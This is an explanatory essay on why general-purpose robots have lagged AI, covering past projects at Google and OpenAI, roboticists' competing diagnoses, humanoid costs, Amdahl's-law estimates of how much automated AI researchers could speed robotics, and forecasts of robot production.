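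Google had up to 14 robot arms practise picking office and household objects out of bins. Their first attempts were random and rarely worked. Each day, the researchers used the latest attempts to train a neural network that took a camera image and a possible movement, and predicted whether the grasp would succeed. The next day, the arms used the new network to repeatedly choose the movement with the best predicted chance of success as the gripper approached an object.

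After about 800,000 attempts, or 3,000 robot-hours, the arms had learned some behaviours that nobody had programmed, such as pushing one object away from a group before grasping it. Levine compared them with children, who grasp reliably after about a year. A child has been awake for about 4,400 hours by then, which is longer than the robots had practised, but the robots spent all their time grasping.

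Levine stated the project's hypothesis in *Neural network helps these robots learn dexterity*: "Large datasets will have a transformative effect on robot capability." But the project's best-known result is evidence for the value of a better method. The robot failed in 34% of its first 30 picks on average when it chose a grasp from a single image and carried it out without looking again, compared with 18% when it kept watching and adjusting. The researchers had trained both versions on the same data, so the extra feedback explains the improvement.

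The technical paper, *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, describes a second experiment in which eight robots of another type made over 900,000 attempts, to test whether experience transfers between robots. Google Research's *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes a 2018 successor, in which seven robots practised on more than 1,000 objects. The robots ran for a total of 800 hours over four months, or about an hour a day each. The researchers started with a simple policy they had written, which succeeded 15% to 30% of the time, rather than with random movements as before. They switched to the learned policy once it did better.

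Google then gradually moved from reinforcement learning, in which robots learn by trial and error, to imitation. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, traces the change through Google's papers. An April 2021 paper extended reinforcement learning to more tasks. By February 2022 Google was training robots to copy demonstrations, and by July 2023 it was adapting models already trained on images and text from the web.

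The idea that robots should learn by practising has since come back. Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, whose robots practise after learning from demonstrations. The arm farm's researchers were probably right that robots need to practise, but practice seems to work much better once a robot has learned the basics from people.

Google lost patience with robots before its researchers ran out of ideas. It had bought nine robot companies, and in 2016 it hired Hans Peter Brøndmo to work out what to do with them at X, its laboratory for ambitious projects. Brøndmo thought AI would be the breakthrough. In *Introducing the Everyday Robot Project* (2019), he compared robots with the mainframe computers of the 1960s and 1970s, which were expensive and which experts operated in specially designed places.

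Brøndmo's project, Everyday Robots, ended as a separate effort in 2023. According to X's *Everyday Robots*, Google "consolidated" it into its DeepMind robotics group. In a Wired essay, partly reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Inside Google's 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body* (2024), Brøndmo says Google discontinued its largest bet on robotics and AI. He writes that the work was always likely to take a long time and cost billions of dollars, and he doubts that Silicon Valley's investors will be patient enough. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) quotes him saying that systems of this scale went "way beyond" what venture-funded startups had historically had the patience for. Brøndmo has an obvious reason to blame impatience, since his own project lost its funding, but he also saw firsthand how much the work cost.

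### OpenAI closes its robotics team twice

OpenAI decided to disband its robotics team in October 2020, about a year after its robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube, according to its statement in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. Most people learned of the decision only in June 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, mentioned it to the podcast host Lukas Biewald in *What could make AI conscious?*.

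Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data that its robots generated themselves. Then he saw from GPT-3 how much a model gains from pretraining on a huge collection of text. He said this pretraining gave "100X cheaper IQ points," but robots had no similar collection of data to learn from.

Zaremba also thought that models that understood video might make up for the missing data, but that they needed far more computing power than text models and would be so large that it would be hard to run them fast enough to control a robot. He preferred fields with only one or two problems to solve, and robotics had several at once.

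He still believed in the team's approach and thought that a company devoted to robotics would have continued the work. His diagnosis was therefore partly about OpenAI's goal of reaching artificial general intelligence by the fastest route. OpenAI gave a related reason in its official statement, that reinforcement learning from human feedback was producing faster progress. VentureBeat suspected that money was also a factor. Robots are expensive to develop, and OpenAI had recently taken $1 billion from Microsoft and begun selling access to GPT-3.

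Zaremba suggested that robotics could move forward if someone found a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or if video models became as powerful as text models. A month later, VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) suggested that a general AI system that understood game controllers and camera feeds might quickly learn to teleoperate robots.

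When OpenAI returned to robotics, it tried both of Zaremba's suggestions. It began advertising robotics jobs again in January 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team*. A year later, TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026) reported that about 100 people at the new laboratory were collecting data and training a robotic arm to do household tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* that the team grew out of research on simulating the world.

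In November 2026 OpenAI again broke up its separate robotics team. According to Fortune, as relayed by Ryan in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, the company had expected robotics to build on research such as Sora, its video generator, but concluded that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could handle robot tasks without a separate organisation. In one simulated test by Nvidia, an agent based on Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for the best specialised models.

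OpenAI says it isn't leaving robotics, and Altman reportedly hopes to show a humanoid in 2027. But money was again part of the context, since Altman had told employees to abandon "side quests" as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

Zaremba's diagnosis has held up fairly well, since demonstration data later helped other companies a great deal, but his list of remedies was incomplete. The remedy that led OpenAI to reorganise in 2026 was much closer to VentureBeat's suggestion than to either of his.

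### What roboticists blame now

There is no representative poll of roboticists, so the best guide to how common each view is comes from Understanding AI's 2026 interviews with dozens of founders, engineers and researchers. It reported that most roboticists expect general-purpose robots to need something like an internet-scale record of everyday tasks, and most of the experts interviewed were not optimistic that simulation could replace such a record. Some of the reporting took place at a conference where a surprising number of people worked for data-collection startups, so the interviews may overstate how many roboticists see data as the main limit.

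Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised a project at the Allen Institute for AI, is among the optimists about simulation. His team generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 settings, and the resulting policy could do simple tasks on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. They didn't try cloth, food or tight insertions, where simulation is weakest.

The table compares some current diagnoses with the speakers' own work. The diagnoses come from OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025), Jacobs's *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Hindustan Times, Scientific American, and Automated.

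| Person | Main obstacle named | Own work |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Goldberg, Berkeley | Too little data | Co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose robots collect data as they sort parcels |
| William Shi, AgiBot | Too little data | Sells robots; AgiBot also runs a "data factory" |
| Pulkit Agrawal, MIT | Current ways of training models | Advocates training in simulation |
| Pras Velagapudi, Agility Robotics | Unreliability at complex jobs | Makes robots that move boxes in warehouses |
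| Benjie Holson, Robust AI | Reliability and safety | Works for Brooks's company, which makes wheeled robots |
| Martial Hebert, Carnegie Mellon | Testing and validation | Has just opened a large centre for physical testing |
| Ani Kelkar, McKinsey | Installation and safety costs | Advises companies on such spending |

Nearly everyone names a problem close to their own work. Even modest-sounding statements can serve the speaker's interests. Velagapudi says robot butlers remain out of reach, but Agility sells to warehouses and loses little by saying so. Kaan Dogrusoz runs Weave Robotics, which makes laundry-folding robots for a narrower market, and he calls two-legged humanoids "the Newtons of our times," after Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

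When academics aren't asked for a single bottleneck, they often don't name one. *Robotics* (Majumdar, 2023), a survey that the Princeton roboticist wrote mainly for himself, lists more than 20 open problems, including coping with new situations, simulating contact, predicting when a policy will fail, and updating a robot without losing its existing abilities.

Lambert also doubts that one answer fits every machine. In 2023 he thought Google's household robots were limited by the quality and quantity of their data, and racing drones by the need for extremely rapid control. For DeepMind's work on controlling fusion reactors, he pointed to inaccurate simulation and the small number of real trials. If he is right, experts thinking of different machines can name different bottlenecks without disagreeing.

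### Are robots simply too expensive?

A commenter in the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* argues that robots are "bottlenecked on ROI" (return on investment) rather than on hardware or software, because people remain much cheaper for many jobs. A general-purpose robot also has to compete with machines built for one job, which usually do it more cheaply or reliably.

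Falling humanoid prices offer a partial test of this explanation. Unitree's average price fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025. If the purchase price had been the main obstacle, factories and shops should have started buying large numbers of humanoids for ordinary work. Yet most robots shipped in the first half of 2026 still went to entertainment, data collection or research.

The test is imperfect because an average price can fall when a company sells more small robots, and because companies may take years to adapt to a cheaper machine. But Ludovic Righetti of New York University has seen a similar fall in the price of comparable robots, from about $1 million for one of his first humanoids in the mid-2000s to around $50,000 today.

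Kelkar estimates that the robot itself accounts for only about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deploying robots. Most of the rest goes on systems to protect people from fast, heavy equipment. At that ratio, a 72% cut in the robot's price lowers the total by only about 14%. Lighter humanoids might avoid some of the safety costs, but Kelkar warns that their reliability is far from guaranteed.

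Reliability affects the return as much as price does. Suppose a robot lasts 4,000 working hours and does a third as much per hour as a person (these numbers are invented). At Unitree's 2023 price of about $82,600, the purchase would cost $62 for each hour's worth of human work. At the 2025 price of about $23,200, it would cost $17. Constant supervision by a worker who earns $20 an hour would add $60 to either figure, or only $6 if the robot were reliable enough for one worker to watch ten.

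Better algorithms, data or hardware could each raise the return on investment, so it isn't a fourth cause alongside them. The fall in humanoid prices is strong evidence against the claim that a high purchase price is all that keeps humanoids from doing useful work.

Cheaper robots may also help indirectly, by making experiments easier. In *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, a forum discussion among roboticists, one participant estimates that experiments with a useful two-legged robot start at about $100,000, while anyone with a $2,000 laptop can develop software. At the 2025 average price, $100,000 would buy four Unitree humanoids. The large share of robots that go to research and data collection suggests that lower prices have made experiments easier before making robots worth using for regular work.

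### Why the diagnoses changed

One explanation is that roboticists overcame each obstacle and then ran into the next. Computers became fast enough to run large neural networks, and shared software made it easier for laboratories to build on each other's work. On this view, earlier diagnoses were mostly right when they were made, and today's diagnosis, a lack of data, is probably right too, but roboticists will run into another obstacle once they have enough data.

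The history is less orderly than this explanation implies. Brooks blamed internal models in 1991, but researchers now train world models in the hope that robots will plan better with them. Levine was betting on large datasets in 2016, several years before a lack of data became the usual diagnosis. Researchers also set some obstacles aside without overcoming them, and returned to them when a new method made them worth attempting again.

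Fashion and funding explain some of the timing. OpenAI left robotics when language models were beginning to make money, returned during an investment boom, and reorganised before a planned share sale. The success of language models also convinced many roboticists that they needed more data. That was a reasonable inference, and Zaremba made it openly. But roboticists who all drew it from GPT-3 don't provide independent evidence, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to.

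People may also name whatever they work on as the bottleneck. The table fits this explanation, but researchers' views could instead determine what they work on, since someone who thinks data are the bottleneck has good reason to start collecting them. Either way, a statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Zaremba closed a team he was proud of, and Holson publicly admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers. The claim that robots need more data deserves much less weight when it comes from a company that sells robot data.

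Roboticists have been better at noticing obstacles than at judging how long they would last. Zaremba recalls that some people at OpenAI suggested reinforcement learning might be a dead end, before existing methods worked extremely well at a larger scale on the video game Dota. In 2021 he said that simulated humanoids had been walking for years but "none of it works in reality." Now practically every humanoid company trains its robots to walk in simulation. Lambert wrote in 2023 that a link between YouTube videos and robot control seemed "a bit too far out," but robots have since learned some skills partly from videos of people.

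These mistakes all came from underestimating what a method could do in the laboratory, whereas predictions about products tend to be too optimistic. Hebert says people consistently underestimate the effort needed to test a robot until it is safe around the public. Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. After seeing robots complete his household tasks, he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, still allowing for a long delay between a video and a product.

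Unreliability is now the best-supported diagnosis, because a university dean, a humanoid maker and an engineer at a rival company all stress it. But it is less informative than the older ones. Zaremba said robots lacked data, so OpenAI knew what to collect when it returned to robotics. Unreliability, like poor transfer, could be caused by algorithms, data or hardware.

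## What automated researchers could and could not speed up

Roboticists have often misjudged how long an obstacle would last. So far, human researchers have done the research needed to remove these obstacles, but AI systems might do much of it far faster. A robot would still take a couple of minutes to try putting a carrot on a plate, however fast the system that trained it works.

### The argument from physical feedback

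Inference Magazine argues that rapid progress in AI research wouldn't automatically carry over to robotics, because the two fields test ideas differently. A laboratory can test whether a new automated AI researcher is better than the last one entirely on computers. But testing whether a new learning algorithm helps a robot fold shirts requires running the robot, which is slow and expensive. Automated researchers could build better simulators to replace some of these tests, but not all.

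The essay makes a similar argument about hardware, since engineers have to test new materials physically. Better AI would reduce the number of prototypes engineers have to build, but building the remaining ones would then become the bottleneck. This conclusion depends on how good simulation gets. To design a magnetic robot shoulder without building prototypes, for example, AI would have to balance strength, weight, durability and ease of manufacture in simulation.

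In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner answers a similar objection about AI research. Laboratories have limited computing power for experiments, so a million times as many researchers wouldn't make progress a million times as fast. He still expects automated researchers to get at least ten times as much out of the same computers, because they would choose their experiments better. They would have read every paper in the field and learned from every previous result. They might also be able to tell from the first 1% of a training run whether the rest is worth running.

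Researchers who could predict which ideas would have large effects would also save robot time. They would need less testing per idea, because large improvements take far fewer attempts to detect than small ones, and they would test fewer bad ideas. As an invented example, if one idea in 20 works for a human team and one in two works for an AI team, the AI team needs to test a tenth as many ideas for each success.

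Current AI systems have not yet shown such good judgement. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of coding agents that work on robots and other physical systems, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe two discouraging results. In one study, researchers compared scoring rules for reinforcement learning after brief training. The comparisons were unreliable while the policy was still incompetent, which is when stopping early would save the most. In the other, three cheap language models ran a year of experiments in simulated greenhouses and then recommended how to control the climate. Their recommendations were close to a standard grower's setting and did worse than those of a conventional optimisation program. Stronger models might plan better, but these three had planted in just two batches, so nothing they measured during the season changed what they planted.

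### A formula for the speed-up

Suppose that a share f of a project's time goes on physical work that nobody can hasten, and that AI does the rest k times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by:

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on several processors. For example, a project might take 100 days, half of them spent on robot tests. If AI does everything else 100 times as fast, the tests still take 50 days and the other work takes half a day. The project then takes 50.5 days, about half as long as before.

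| Physical share of the time (f) | Speed-up if k = 10 | Speed-up if k = 100 | Limit, however fast the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When half or more of the work is physical, making the AI ten times faster hardly speeds up the research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. By the formula, a field can speed up tenfold only if physical work takes no more than a tenth of its research time, or if AI shortens the physical work too. Forethought expects less acceleration in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development.

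The physical share isn't fixed, however. In the 50.5-day project, robot tests take up 99% of the time, so researchers would have every reason to spend their abundant thinking on shortening them. They could run more robots in parallel, move some tests into a better simulator, or find a method that learns from fewer attempts. If these changes make the physical work m times as fast, the formula becomes:

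1 ÷ (f ÷ m + (1 − f) ÷ k)

With f = 0.5, k = 100 and m = 10, the project runs 18 times as fast instead of twice as fast. How much robotics speeds up therefore depends mostly on m.

Some physical work is much harder to shorten. Suppose a new robot battery has to survive 1,000 cycles, each with four hours of use and 90 minutes of charging. The test takes about 230 days, whether the laboratory tests one battery or a hundred at once. A good enough researcher might predict the result from the first 100 cycles, which take about 23 days, but would first need complete tests of similar batteries to check that such predictions are accurate.

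### Computation and physical work in each part of robotics

The table applies the first formula, with k = 100, to six parts of robotics. The values of f are rough guesses about research as people do it today.

| Part | What a computer can do | What is physical | Guess at f | Speed-up | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning methods | Write, train and compare methods | Try the best ones on real robots | 0.2–0.5 | 2–5 | Moderately: agents already do this for single tasks |
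| Data collection | Choose what to record; generate simulated examples | Record people and robots | 0.7–0.9 | 1.1–1.4 | Not very: simulated examples may replace many real ones |
| Simulators | Write faster and more accurate code | Measure friction, stiffness and wear | 0.05–0.2 | 5–17 | Fairly for rigid parts, less for cloth and food |
| Evaluation | Design tests, score videos, discard weak policies | Run robots and reset scenes | 0.8–0.95 | 1.1–1.2 | Fairly, if the number of robots stays the same |
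| Hands and sensors | Design parts and predict stresses | Build prototypes and wear them out | 0.5–0.8 | 1.2–2 | Moderately: better simulation could save prototypes |
| Batteries | Search for materials and model cells | Make cells, age them and test their safety | 0.7–0.9 | 1.1–1.4 | Fairly for ageing, less for finding materials |

The low figures for data collection and evaluation are misleading on their own, because a laboratory with enough money can improve them by buying robots. Extra money helps less with hands and batteries, which have similar figures, because part of the work is waiting for them to wear out.

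AI can also replace some data collection with computation. In Li and colleagues' system, PyRUA-DataFarm, a coding agent rebuilds a task in simulation from one recording of the real robot. The agent then writes a program that does the task there, and a video model makes the simulated recordings look real. Policies trained on 100 of these recordings per task succeeded in 93 of 100 real attempts across five two-armed tasks, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the scores were 87 and 46, respectively.

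Setting up a task cost $21 on average, and each further recording cost $0.80, so 100 recordings cost about $100. This is strong evidence that automated researchers could reduce the number of demonstrations needed for a new task, but weaker evidence that they could do without real data, because all the policies started from Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had already been trained on data from many real robots.

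Another experiment in the survey measured how much an AI system gains when it can repeat tests freely. GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for simulated robots and could see only what the robots' sensors detected. It succeeded at 28% of the tests when it couldn't reset the scene, and at 53% when it could save the scene at any point and return to it, which isn't possible with real robots. In most of the successes with saved scenes, the model retried a difficult stage without repeating what came before.

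Automatic scoring is also less reliable for robots than for code. In a test of 13 vision-language systems that judged whether a robot had succeeded, the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Thousands of automated researchers could try many ideas, but with scoring this inaccurate they would keep many that don't work.

### AI agents that do robotics research

Eureka, an early example, used a language model to write the scoring rules for reinforcement learning in simulation. It wrote 16 rules at a time, trained a policy with each, and used a summary of the results to write better ones. According to Li and colleagues, its rules outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks in 29 simulated environments. Without the summaries, its average score fell by 28.6% on one set of tasks. Every new rule required training a whole policy, and *Towards Agentic Robots*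 (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computing power, even without a real robot.

Training that worked in simulation didn't always work on real robots. A four-legged robot trained with one of Eureka's rules, but without varied physical settings or a safety instruction, didn't move forward in the real world. Eureka's successor, DrEureka, used a language model to choose how widely to vary friction and other settings during training. Its best policy produced a walking speed of 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed one.

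By 2026, agents were changing much more of the training process. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent used four graphics chips to run experiments on simulated four-legged walking, and had to handle software faults as well as research questions. Another agent, RoboCoach, enlarged a model, altered its training images and fixed faulty code. Across four real tasks, its policies succeeded in an average of 68% of attempts, compared with 51% for reference policies with similar budgets. Each task had only 10 or 18 attempts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

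HARBOR, which writes the simulated task as well as the training code, had more uneven results. With three simulators, its policies succeeded in four to nine of ten attempts at each real task. With a fourth, they succeeded in at most two of ten, mainly because the agents struggled to find physics settings that allowed stable control.

The most direct evidence comes from the real two-armed robots that Import AI described. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents eight identical robot stations and had them improve policies by running their own experiments. People helped set this up by recording a few minutes of successes and failures, which the agents used to write programs that scored each attempt. To check that a zip tie was fastened, for example, an agent combined two camera views, because one view alone could be misleading. People also gave feedback as the agents worked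 out how to reset the scene.

The agents then worked without people, reading research papers, changing the training code, running the robots and studying the videos. Each agent worked on its own robot and could copy successful changes from the others. In the pin task, the goal was 50 successes in a row. The agents tried dozens of ideas, but a few accounted for most of the progress. Keeping the policy close to the demonstrations while it practised helped most, adding 10.8 percentage points to the average success rate. Adjusting how many examples the policy learned from at once added only 0.9 points.

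The headline success rate of 99% allowed the robot up to eight retries within each attempt. Even on that measure, 50 successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the policy works at least 94% of the time. Real robots were also harder to work with than simulation. Three agents, based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot, all learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but only one managed it with a real robot.

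Xiao and colleagues also found that going from one robot and agent to eight cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight robots therefore made the block task only 2.5 times as fast, which fits Amdahl's law if a little under a third of the work couldn't be shared. If that fraction stayed the same, even a thousand robots would make the research only about three times as fast.

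The limit probably came partly from the agents. In the pin task, agents in larger teams spent a larger share of their time reading each other's results and a smaller share running robots. Their use of language-model tokens also rose faster than the number of robots. Better agents might share the work more efficiently, so three may not be a permanent limit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that m grows in proportion to the number of robots.

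Anthropic's robot-dog experiments show a much larger speed-up when most of the work is software. For Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the company randomly divided eight researchers who weren't robotics experts into two teams, and let one of them use Claude. In the second phase, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A person plugged in the laptop, entered the initial prompt and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, such as connecting to the dog's camera, the times were:

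| | Time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with an earlier Claude model | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Claude was about 19 times as fast as the faster team. An experienced roboticist would have been a tougher comparison. One wrote a program that fetched the ball, which Claude failed to do. None of the tasks involved training a policy to control the robot dog's legs.

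AI research was only partly automated by late 2026. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, report that coding agents could write code, run experiments on computers and analyse the results for increasingly long periods. But fully autonomous agents explored a narrow range of ideas and tended to pursue quick improvements, so the researchers designed their own system to work alongside people. Li and colleagues cite an October 2026 survey that found no independently verified case in robotics of an AI system repeatedly improving its own ability to improve.

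### How long capable robots might take to follow

If people working alone would need 20 more years (an invented figure) to develop a capable robot, the first formula with k = 100 gives a delay of about 2 years for f = 0.1, 10 years for f = 0.5 and 18 years for f = 0.9. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a few years at most fits a low physical share. That follows from his view that the hardware is nearly ready, because developing training methods takes less physical work than developing new hands. If robots need several generations of new hands, his forecast is probably too short.

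Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the organisation calls a rough research note, predicts that robotics will change later than AI, and more slowly at first. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training finishes, but would need years to build millions of robots.

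Forethought therefore expects AI to direct human workers first, using cameras and microphones to watch their work and give advice. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. More productive workers would multiply output by about two, better-run organisations by about three, and having more people do manual work by about two. An AI researcher could similarly direct people in robot laboratories to reset scenes and assemble prototypes, but this would not make the tests themselves faster.

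Robot factories that build more robot factories would come next. The world's most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years, and Forethought estimates that the first doubling with AI in control would take about one. One of its calculations starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who earn $40,000 a year:

$100,000 ÷ (6 × $40,000 a year) = 5 months

The robot would earn back its cost in five months, but building new factories that quickly would be expensive, so the estimate rises to one or two years. Without the cost of human planning and design, it falls back to about one year.

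Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought thinks the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. On those assumptions, going from 10,000 robots to 100 million, a little over 13 doublings, would take between two and eight years. But the calculation assumes that robots can already do every physical task as well as a person, so it gives little indication of how soon anyone could build the first such robot.

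In Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, forecast when AI will reach a more demanding milestone. AI systems would have to be able to run the mines, factories and power plants they depend on, and keep growing in number, if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

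Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. That is longer than Forethought's assumptions imply, but less than half of his 50-year estimate, so most of his disagreement with the faster forecasts must be about the prototype and the many other jobs that keep an economy running. He cites Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. When he wrote about them six years earlier, they seemed ready to spread everywhere and needed no major hardware breakthrough, but they still aren't common.

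Brooks is also sceptical, and says that the technologies that reshaped the world's economy each took more than 50 years of continuous, large-scale use to do so. This is a good reason to expect a delay between building a capable robot and transforming the economy. It is weaker evidence about robots that build their own factories, because earlier technologies such as electricity and shipping containers could not do that.

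| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Time | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Delay that robotics adds to AI's physical effects | A few years at most | Robots mainly lack better algorithms |
| Forethought | First doubling of robots under AI control | About a year | Robots can already do any manual job |
| Cotra | AI that can sustain itself without people | More likely than not within 10 years | Robots lack intelligence more than good bodies |
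| Lee | The same | Median of 50 years | Hands, durability and repair improve slowly |
| Brooks | A technology reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of use | Robots spread like earlier technologies |

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. Cotra wants to know how fast robot hands are improving and whether $100 million would be enough to build a great one. If it would, the delay is mostly a matter of money. If nobody knows how to build one at any price, her forecast depends more on AI making new discoveries, and she thinks AI far more intelligent than people might find a way to do without humanoid robots. Lee would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids multiplied quickly, even with poor hands, because people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs.
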